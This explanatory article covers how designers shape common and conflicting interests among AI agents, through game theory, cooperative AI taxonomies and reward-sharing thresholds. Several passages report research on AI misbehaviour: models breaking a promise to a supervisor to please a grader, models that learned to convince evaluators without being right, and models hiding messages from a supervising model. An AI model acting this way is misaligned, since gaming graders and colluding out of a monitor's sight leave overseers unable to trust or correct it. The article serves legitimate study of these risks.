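# Interest alignment between AI agents as a design choice

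## Common interest, conflicting interest and the principals behind AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Agents increasingly interact with one another as they trade in the same markets, share roads and computing resources, and negotiate for people. The results depend largely on the agents' degree of common interest, meaning how far outcomes that are better for one are also better for the others. Two robots that a warehouse runs to fill the same orders have a high degree of common interest, while two chess programs playing each other have none. Research on cooperation between AI systems often classifies interactions by this degree. People also influence it when they build the agents, instruct them and write the rules under which they interact.

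Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold on behalf of staff at the company's San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how their agent should negotiate. The employees were the agents' principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. Buyer and seller both gain from a worthwhile sale, but every extra dollar on the price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Claude worked for both sides, so the conflict over price came from whom each agent represented.

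### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes such situations as games. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player either cooperates (in the story, by staying silent) or defects (by confessing), without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), with player A's payoff first in each cell and player B's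 second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is A's best reply in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do or know B's payoffs. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

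Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the argument holds whatever the exact numbers, as long as each player ranks defecting alone above mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation above mutual defection, and mutual defection above cooperating alone. The players need not be selfish, because the payoffs can represent any goals. Two agents working for different charities could face the same dilemma. But the payoffs must reflect everything the players care about. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns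 that if the table listed only sums of money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other's income, and the table would then misdescribe the game.

A social dilemma is any game with partly conflicting interests in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. It can involve many players. For example, each user of a common fishery gains by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, among documented reliability problems, AI agents that failed to manage shared resources because individual incentives conflicted with collective welfare.

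Social welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. In the table it is 4 under mutual cooperation, 3 if only one player cooperates and 2 under mutual defection. Adding payoffs assumes that a point to A is worth as much as a point to B, an assumption the argument for defection did not require. The sum also leaves out everyone who is affected but is not a player. For example, two sellers who "cooperate" by keeping prices high raise their joint payoff, but their customers pay more. Cooperation that harms others and that the designers did not want or the law forbids is called collusion.

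### Three kinds of game

In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically, like two friends who have lost each other in a crowd and want only to meet. In a pure-conflict game, such as chess, any gain to one player is a loss to the other. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller haggle. The prisoner's dilemma is also a mixed-motive game, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would rather defect alone than have the other do so.

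Two agents can want the same thing and still have conflicting interests. If both want a prize that only one can win, their objectives are symmetric, as Hammond and colleagues point out, but they rank the outcomes in opposite ways. Their interests would coincide if they won or lost the prize as a team.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) showed that changing only the rule for awarding prizes can turn one kind of game into another. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. The game is pure conflict if Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one. It is a common-interest game if both win whenever they choose the same station. It has mixed motives if both win by choosing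 the same station but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other. The trains, stations and available moves are the same in all three cases, so whoever writes the prize rule decides which game the two men are playing.

### Who writes the prize rule for AI agents

When a single principal deploys several agents on one task, the natural choice is to give them a common interest. A literature review system can work this way, with a lead agent that splits the user's question into parts and gives each part to another agent. People rarely have exactly the same interests. Even teammates who want to win the match may each want to score the winning point. Hammond and colleagues think developers can more easily give several AI agents precisely the same goal.

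Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, separate "vertical" problems, which concern an agent's relation to its own principal, from "horizontal" ones, which arise among several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problems does not solve the horizontal ones, because an agent that serves its principal perfectly will also pursue that principal's quarrels. Two such agents with different principals can therefore come into conflict. A single agent may also have several principals. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, names as its principals Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model and the end users.

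An agent's "interest" can mean the principal's payoff, such as the money or time the principal gains from an outcome. It can also mean the reward signal from which the agent learned, or the goal that the trained agent actually pursues, which observers have to infer from its behaviour.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the difference matters. Suppose developers train both agents with a reward equal to the sum of the two principals' payoffs. Each agent then receives 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one of them cooperates and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reward whatever the other does, and the rewards form a common-interest game. The principals' payoffs stay as they were in the original table. If only A's developer trains this way, A's agent cooperates, and A's principal gets 0 if B's agent defects. Whether this training benefits a principal therefore depends on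 what the other side's developer does.

Even this assumes that the reward measures the intended payoffs correctly and that the agent learns to pursue them. Either assumption can be wrong. Researchers call it goal misspecification when a developer or user sets a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

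An agent can also learn a different goal even when the reward is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The goal an agent learns therefore depends on the situations it trains in as well as the reward.

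In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They further trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in the run, the copy that associated reward with task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that associated reward with honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

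These were unfinished models, and the trend towards the grader's preferences was stronger on some tasks than others. Still, the result matters for designing common interest through rewards. An agent of this kind may cooperate with other agents during training because it has learned what the grader favours, in which case it may not keep cooperating when no grader is present.

### What a designer can change

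Identifiable people thus partly determine the players' payoffs and rewards and, to some extent, their goals. To work out who sets them and whether they could set them differently, one has to separate changes in what the players want or receive from changes in what they know, can say to one another or can expect from future play. Both kinds of change can produce cooperation, but only the first kind changes how much common interest the players have in the game itself.

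Repeated play is the classic case of cooperation without any change to the payoff table. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every day, and each values tomorrow's payoff at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects. Lasting cooperation is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*). A player who defects today gets 3 today and 1 on every later day, which is worth 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is worth at least as much when *d* is one half or more. The immediate gain from defecting is unchanged, but the prospect of losing future cooperation now offsets it. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect every day.

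When agents already share an interest, information and conventions can decide whether they succeed. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules that had them pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Both models had the same aim but lacked a common rule, so a more closely shared reward would not have helped. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the players' interests conflict, and defection remains each one's best reply however long they talk.

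The line between helping agents cooperate and changing their payoffs is not always sharp. Dafoe and colleagues group the skills and arrangements that support cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first two mostly leave payoffs unchanged. Commitments and institutions can change them, for example when a player backs a promise with money or an institution imposes fines.

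Six kinds of choice act on what the players want or receive:

- Developers can use reward sharing, which gives each agent a fixed fraction of the other agents' rewards.
- One player can offer another a side payment, a binding promise to pay if a stated outcome occurs; Schelling had already noted that an offer of compensation can turn pure conflict into a mixed-motive game.
- Players can agree on a contract, a set of outcome-dependent payments that takes effect only if the players concerned accept it.
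- A developer can train several agents together on one shared reward, such as the success of the whole team.
- Principals can instruct their agents to pursue a different objective, for example one that gives weight to the other side's results.
- Legislators and courts can change what principals stand to gain, including in the opposite direction, where the law tries to keep competing sellers from acting on their common interest in high prices.

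## Do cooperative AI taxonomies treat interests as fixed?

Dafoe and colleagues sort cooperation problems by the agents' degree of common interest, and Hammond and colleagues sort failures between AI agents the same way. Both groups treat the agents' interests as fixed while they classify, and both later discuss ways to change them. A reader who stops at the classification can mistake the degree of common interest for a given fact about the agents, like their number, and miss that somebody may have chosen their interests.

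### Three classes and 144 games

Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation problems along four dimensions: the degree of common interest, the kinds of agents trying to cooperate (people, machines or organisations), whether the researcher wants to help one participant or the whole population, and the scope of the research field. They divide the first dimension into pure common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict, and place mixed motives in the "broad middle".

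The simplest games, in which two players each choose between two strategies, show how much room there is for cooperation. Each game has four outcomes, which a player who is never indifferent between two outcomes can rank in 24 ways. Two such players have 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows of the table, the columns or both only relabels the strategies, so each game appears four times and 144 distinct games remain. In six of them the players rank the outcomes identically, and in another six they are in pure conflict, ranking the outcomes in exactly opposite orders. The other 132, including the prisoner's dilemma, are mixed-motive games. Pure conflict is even rarer with more than two players, because two players can usually gain by cooperating against a third.

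Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world. The count alone cannot show this, since it weights every game equally, regardless of how often people or AI agents face it. But compared with the count, research seems to focus disproportionately on pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues examined which multi-agent papers each field cites, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" as a rough guide to a paper's subject. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of these citations went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. One likely reason is that two-player games of pure conflict are unusually easy to solve. Interests were a design choice here too, because a researcher who chooses to train agents on chess also chooses its scoring rule.

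Dafoe and colleagues also note that a game's class can change. Even when two players rank all outcomes in opposite orders, letting one player give up some of their payoff to benefit the other can introduce common interest, as long as their payoffs are not perfectly negatively correlated. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 1 and 0 to A, and 0, 1 and 4 to B. Now suppose someone adds an option for A to give 3 points to B in the first outcome. With this gift, the outcome is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, and both prefer it to the second outcome. Whoever added the option has turned the game into one with mixed motives, whether or not A would make the gift.

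### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents' objectives are the same, partly overlapping or opposed, and by whether people want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or compete, as in most markets.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, as when the two driving models pulled to opposite sides of the road. Agents can also miscoordinate because they cannot tell whose action caused a good or bad result or have no time to communicate. Hammond and colleagues expect these problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

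Conflict, in the broad sense, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game where an alternative would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing often qualify. In a 2024 experiment, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on managing a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Greater capability does not necessarily help, because it can also make an agent better at pursuing its own interest at the others' expense.

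Collusion, or unwanted cooperation, can be hard to detect. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one language model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it without a supervising model noticing. OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time. Such hidden communication could defeat safety methods in which one AI system checks another.

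An observer who knew all the agents' payoffs still could not tell whether their cooperation was collusion, because that depends on what the designers or the public wanted, or on what the law allowed.

Hammond and colleagues also discuss where common and conflicting objectives come from. A single principal may give several agents a shared goal because parts of the job must happen at the same time, the whole is too complex for one agent, or the others can carry on if one fails. Separate principals can also have nearly identical interests without anyone arranging it. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road both have far more to lose from a collision than to gain from risky overtaking. Training can also create conflict if developers select agents by their performance relative to other agents, because one agent's loss then becomes another's gain.

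### The charge that classification hides design choices

Conitzer's *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made a version of this criticism before either classification appeared. Conitzer observed that economists and AI researchers usually take an agent's preferences as given. This does no harm in chess, Go or poker, because the rules define who is playing and what counts as winning, but anyone who deploys an AI system in the world has to decide both. Conitzer's examples include social media systems that show people whatever gets the most positive feedback, which may make society more polarised. A better objective may not be enough to correct this, and designers may also have to reconsider whom each part of the system acts for.

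Designers can even choose the number of players. A carmaker could give each car an agent that puts its owner first, or it could run the whole fleet as a single system, in which case there would be no game between the cars. Conitzer points out that mixtures are also possible, such as cars that drive selfishly but share all their data, or drive altruistically but share little.

More common interest is not always better for the public. Conitzer cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people would be unlikely to buy self-driving cars that did not put their occupants' safety first. If so, "selfish" cars might prevent more deaths overall, because more people would adopt a safer technology.

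The best textual evidence for the charge that cooperative AI taxonomies treat interests as fixed is a statement by Dafoe and colleagues that Cooperative AI "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given". In context, they are leaving the "vertical" problems, between an agent and its own principal, to alignment researchers. It is reasonable to take the principals' preferences as given, since a buyer is entitled to want a low price. But developers write the agents' rewards, which can differ from the principals' payoffs. The charge is fair to the extent that the statement does not distinguish the principals' preferences from the agents' rewards.

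### One failed interaction under four reward rules

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that together provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. The people who want good service are not players in the game. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If both choose the same quality, they split the bonus.

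If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, so it gains by undercutting. The other agent then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0, where each gets only 2. Both choosing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, although both agents and the public would be much better off at 7. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma.

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the example to show that agents with almost the same objective as humanity can still produce a terrible result. The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the reward rule. The table compares their rule, in the first row, with three others a designer could write. Where the agents choose different qualities, the payoff of the agent that chose 6 comes first. The table includes only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

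| Reward rule | Both choose 7 | One chooses 6, the other 7 | Both choose 0 | Equilibria | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus a bonus of 4 | 9, 9 | 10, 6 | 2, 2 | Both choose 0 | Mixed-motive |
| Quality plus a bonus of 1 | 7.5, 7.5 | 7, 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | Both choose the same quality, at any level | Mixed-motive |
| Quality only | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | Both choose the same quality, at any level | Common-interest |
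| Bonus of 4 only | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | Both choose 0 | Pure-conflict |

Removing the bonus turns the interaction into a common-interest game. Choosing 7 is then never worse for an agent than any other choice, so capable agents should reach the best outcome. But both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium, because neither agent can improve the service alone. If the agents were stuck there, the same bad service would count as miscoordination instead of conflict, and the remedy would be to get them to change their choices together.

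Cutting the bonus from 4 to 1 removes the incentive to undercut, but the game stays in the mixed-motive class because each agent would still rather be the one with the lower quality. An agent that drops from 7 to 6 loses a point of quality and gains only half a point of bonus. With steps of one point, undercutting benefits an agent only if the bonus is greater than 2, a threshold that a designer who looked only at the game's class would miss.

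If the agents receive only the bonus, the game is one of pure conflict. Hammond and colleagues leave out situations of pure conflict in which people want cooperation, because no agent can gain there without an equal loss to others. This makes sense for studying how agents might cooperate in a given game. But it also excludes a failure that the designer could fix by rewriting the reward, so the charge that the taxonomy treats interests as fixed is strong here.

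The repair works only if the designer is free to remove the bonus. Conitzer and Oesterheld offer another reading of their example, in which each agent perfectly serves a different group of people and the groups' wishes conflict slightly. The bonus then represents something the groups want, so deleting it from the agents' rewards would improve the service but not resolve the groups' disagreement.

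### Why researchers hold interests still

Finding an equilibrium, or working out what a smaller bonus would achieve, requires fixing the payoffs first, so each row of the table assumes a single reward rule. In a 2020 workshop talk, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, the political scientist Fearon separated two problems. One is how to reach a good collective outcome with a given set of preferences and constraints. The other, which economists call mechanism design, is how to shape the preferences and constraints so that agents make better choices. A designer working on the second problem has to solve the first for each rule under consideration.

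Dafoe and colleagues draw on this distinction. They report Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem, and they discuss ways to do it at length. A commitment can change the game by changing payoffs or by removing an option entirely, as when an invading army burns its boats.

Suppose an institution fines every player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma 2 points. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, but a player who defects alone now gets 1 instead of 3, and mutual defection gives each −1. Cooperating is now the best reply whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. It is still mixed-motive, because if only one player defects, each would rather be the one who does.

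Adding fines or payments to a game produces another game, which can be classified in the same way. A researcher can even model the designer as a player who moves first and chooses the rules, so the theory can represent design choices. But the researcher has to decide to include the designer, and an analysis that leaves the designer out will not show what the designer could have done differently.

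Hammond and colleagues, too, discuss remedies that change agents' interests. They recommend research on peer incentivisation, in which agents learn to transfer some of their payoff to others to encourage cooperation. They also suggest training environments that reward cooperation and, where people want competition, changes to rewards that make collusion less likely. These were mostly research directions when they wrote in 2025. Peer incentivisation had worked only with relatively simple agents and environments, and nobody had really transferred it to agents based on language models.

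They also give a practical reason for treating interests as fixed. When private, self-interested developers build agents independently, a remedy that requires changing the agents' objectives is unlikely to help, because no one has the authority to change them all. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published Hammond and colleagues' work, considers the objection that developers could simply make agents friendly and altruistic. It concedes that no law of nature requires AI agents to behave like people, but argues that developers have financial incentives to build agents that are also strategic and hard to exploit. This is a good reason to expect conflict between agents but a weaker reason to treat their interests as fixed, since it attributes those interests to commercial pressures that laws or payments might change.

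### Incentives as an explicit variable

Some recent work still starts from the agents' goals. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), for example, distinguishes environments partly by whether agents pursue individual goals that may diverge. But it also argues that alignment must be a dynamic and social process, which makes agreement between agents something to work towards. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of language model agents, goes further and devotes a section to payoffs. The section covers transfers between agents, extra rewards for cooperation, and penalties as ways to align individual incentives with the system's objective.

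Designers may also want to reduce common interest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls for a separate research agenda on mechanisms that make agents act on their principal's behalf. Its candidates include reputation systems, audits and tournaments. A tournament rewards agents by rank, so it sets their interests against each other. That may suit a principal who wants competing answers or fears that the agents will collude.

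*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) treats the agents' interests as partly given and partly chosen. The designer cannot directly observe an agent's capability, its bias relative to the designer, or its beliefs about the other agents. But the designer can choose how to reward the agents, for example by coupling their rewards or by basing them on the agents' reports about one another. Unlike raising an employee's pay, raising an AI agent's reward need not cost money, so the designer can offer much stronger incentives. Their effect still depends on whether the agent pursues the reward.

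Incentives can also protect people who are not players. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes markets for AI agents that reward them for following safety rules and tax externalities, the harm a transaction does to outsiders. Two agents could have a strong common interest in a deal that harms a third party. A tax equal to the harm would make the agents take it into account, but someone would have to measure it and collect the tax.

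*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based tests for language models, first takes the players' interests as given and then tests ways to redesign the games. The researchers measured how the models played the original games, then added one of five mechanisms to each game's description, such as a binding agreement or a contract with penalties for breaking it. The share of play that was best for the group rose by 4 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, while the share that matched a Nash equilibrium hardly changed. But the mechanisms existed only in the prompt, so a model only had to accept that an agreement was binding, whereas agents with separate owners would need someone to enforce it.

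## How much reward sharing resolves a social dilemma

Agents can cooperate without having identical interests. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two agents will cooperate if each gives the other just over a third of its reward, whereas making their interests identical would require each to give half. Researchers have calculated how much sharing cooperation requires in other simple games, and have estimated the amount for more complex games by training agents to play them.

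### The common and conflicting parts of a game

Every two-player game is the sum of a game in which the players' interests coincide and a game in which they conflict. Let A and B be the two players' payoffs in a given outcome. The common part, C, is their average, (A + B)/2. The conflicting part, D, is half the difference between them, (A − B)/2. Player A's payoff is then C + D, and player B's is C − D. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, credit Kalai and Kalai with the observation that each game has only one such split. For the prisoner's dilemma it looks like this:

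| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Common part C | Conflicting part D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Only B cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A's defection lowers the common part by 0.5 and raises the conflicting part by 1.5. A gains 1 on balance, so it defects.

Now suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and gives the rest to the other. A's new reward is

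*s*A + (1 − *s*)B = *s*(C + D) + (1 − *s*)(C − D) = C + (2*s* − 1)D.

By the same steps, B's new reward is C − (2*s* − 1)D. Sharing leaves the common part unchanged and multiplies the conflicting part by 2*s* − 1. If each agent keeps three quarters of its reward, the conflict is half as large. If each keeps half, the conflict disappears and the agents are playing a common-interest game. If each keeps less than half, the conflict returns with the roles reversed, because each agent receives a larger share of the other's reward than of its own. The two rewards add up to the same total for every value of *s*.

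In the prisoner's dilemma, A's defection now lowers its payoff by 0.5 through the common part and raises it by 1.5 × (2*s* − 1) through the conflicting part. The loss is larger than the gain when *s* is below 2/3, so cooperation is then A's best reply whatever B does. At *s* = 0.6, mutual cooperation still gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 1.8 and a lone cooperator 1.2. Like the fine on defectors, sharing at this level leaves a mixed-motive game that is no longer a social dilemma.

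Sharing cannot do the same for a pure-conflict game, because the total payoff is the same in every outcome. As long as each agent keeps more than half of its reward, sharing lowers the stakes but doesn't change either agent's best replies. When each keeps exactly half, both receive the same fixed reward in every outcome. Two chess programs that split every point equally would technically have a common interest, but neither would have a reason to prefer one move to another.

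The relative sizes of C and D are not enough to predict how agents will play. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) treats two games as strategically equivalent if every player gains or loses the same amount in both by switching strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A gets 1 point for defecting and another 2 points if B cooperates. A cannot influence those 2 points, so they don't affect its choice. In a second game, both players receive 1 point for each player who defects. Defecting still gains A exactly 1 point, so the incentives are identical, but this is a common-interest game and mutual defection is its best outcome.

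The prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma because each player controls 2 points that go only to the other. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that payoffs of this kind never affect which outcomes are equilibria, although they do affect how good the equilibria are. Sharing works because it gives each player part of the points it creates for the other. When A cooperates, it loses *s*, its share of the 1 point it gives up, and gains 2(1 − *s*), its share of the 2 points it creates for B. A does better by cooperating if 2(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, which means *s* is below 2/3, the same threshold as before.

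### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this threshold the self-interest level. It is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperating is still in every agent's interest. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where defecting raises a player's own reward by *d* and lowers the other player's by *c*, the self-interest level is *c*/(*c* + *d*). In their example, *d* is 1 and *c* is 3, so each player can keep three quarters of its reward. The more defecting harms the other player relative to what the defector gains, the less the players need to share.

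*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines an older measure, which adds a multiple α of social welfare to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes an equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 1. At this level, each player's new payoff is its own payoff plus the sum of both players' payoffs, or twice its own plus once the other's. Scaling this down so that the total stays the same gives each player two thirds of its own payoff and one third of the other's, which is the same threshold as before.

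The two measures can differ because Apt and Schäfer require only that a best outcome be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. They differ in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality example with its bonus of 4. When both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. If each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, the agent that dropped ends up with 6 + 4*s*. This is less than 9 when *s* is below three quarters, so both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. But if *s* is between half and three quarters, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because an agent that raised its quality alone would not improve the service, and most of the bonus would go to the other agent. Sharing at this level removes the reason to undercut but does not get agents out of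 a bad outcome they have already reached.

In some games the selfishness level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users exhaust a shared resource. When everyone takes the amount that is best for the group, one user can take slightly more, which barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits that user. Any extra weight on a user's own payoff therefore leads to some overuse. A small excess may not matter much in practice, so a measure for realistic games needs some tolerance. The level is also infinite in two standard models of competing firms, Cournot and Bertrand competition. The firms would have to pool their profits completely to reach the outcome that is best for them, which is worse for their customers.

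### Sharing in a larger group

With *n* agents, each keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other *n* − 1. Agent *i*'s reward after sharing is

*s* × (its own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

When *s* is 1/*n*, every agent receives the group's average reward, which researchers call a team reward. If every act of cooperation in a social dilemma raises the group's total reward, then under a team reward it also raises the cooperating agent's own reward, so the self-interest level is at least 1/*n*.

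*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) illustrates the formula with a public goods game. Each of *n* players has $1 and can put any part of it into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among all players. The multiplier is *k*₁ for each player's contribution up to a certain amount, and a lower *k*₂ for anything above that amount. Both multipliers are greater than 1 but less than *n*, so a dollar in the fund produces more than a dollar for the group but returns less than a dollar to the contributor. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing.

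Suppose four players have a dollar each, and the fund triples each player's first 50 cents and doubles the rest. At the higher rate, a contributed dollar returns 75 cents to every player. Sharing doesn't change that return, because everyone receives the same amount, but it lowers the cost of contributing, because a player who held on to the dollar would keep only the share *s* of it. Players therefore contribute their first 50 cents once *s* is below 3/4, and the rest, which returns 50 cents on the dollar, once *s* is below 1/2. In general, with *n* players and multipliers *k*₁ and *k*₂, the thresholds are *k*₁/*n* and *k*₂/*n*. Setting *s* to 0.6 in this example would produce partial cooperation, and each player would end up with $2 instead of the $2.50 from full contributions.

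### Finding the threshold by training agents

Most realistic games have no payoff table from which to calculate a threshold. Willis and colleagues (2025) studied Markov games, which unfold over many steps and in which each action can change the situation agents face next. They estimated the self-interest level by training agents at different values of *s* and comparing the group's total reward in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning.

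- In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples for 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the same patch, but a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.
- In Clean Up, seven agents again collect apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river takes time that an agent could spend collecting.
- In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, a green one gives 2 points that all agents share, and a blue one gives 3 points that everyone except the eater shares. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

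The experiments tested whether reward sharing could change agents that had already learned to behave selfishly, which is a harder test than training cooperative agents from scratch. Training in each game began with one agent and added others one at a time, without sharing, so that the agents could learn the game before facing a full group. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four looked after the apples, but groups of five to seven quickly ate them all. An agent that takes an apple keeps the whole benefit, while the loss from slower regrowth is spread across the group, so its part of the loss shrinks as the group grows.

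The researchers then lowered *s* in stages until every agent had a team reward, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each stage. They repeated the process with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in training. To estimate the threshold, they took the value of *s* with the highest average total reward as a reference. They then used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference, to see which other values did significantly worse. Their estimate was the largest *s* that did not do significantly worse. The table shows the average total reward near the threshold.

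| Share each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The result for Commons Harvest is fairly clear, because the total nearly doubled when self-interest fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and all five runs recovered from the earlier collapse. The estimate for Clean Up depends on the statistical threshold. The researchers counted a result as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at 0.29 was 0.06. The more usual threshold of 0.05 would have put the estimate between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The researchers note that more runs or longer training might also change the figures.

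These shares are much lower than the two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma mostly because the group is larger. When each of seven agents keeps 0.25 of its reward, it gives 0.125 to each of the others, so it values an apple it collects twice as much as one collected by any particular other agent. Two players who each keep two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma have the same 2 to 1 ratio. In Commons Harvest, a share of 0.29 gives a ratio of 2.5 to 1. This ratio is more informative than the share for a designer comparing groups of different sizes.

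Sharing did not raise total reward in Externality Mushrooms, and performance fell slightly as *s* went down. To find out why, the researchers mixed cooperative and selfish agents in different proportions. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, total reward rose with each additional cooperative agent. In Externality Mushrooms, it was highest when the group had one selfish agent, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

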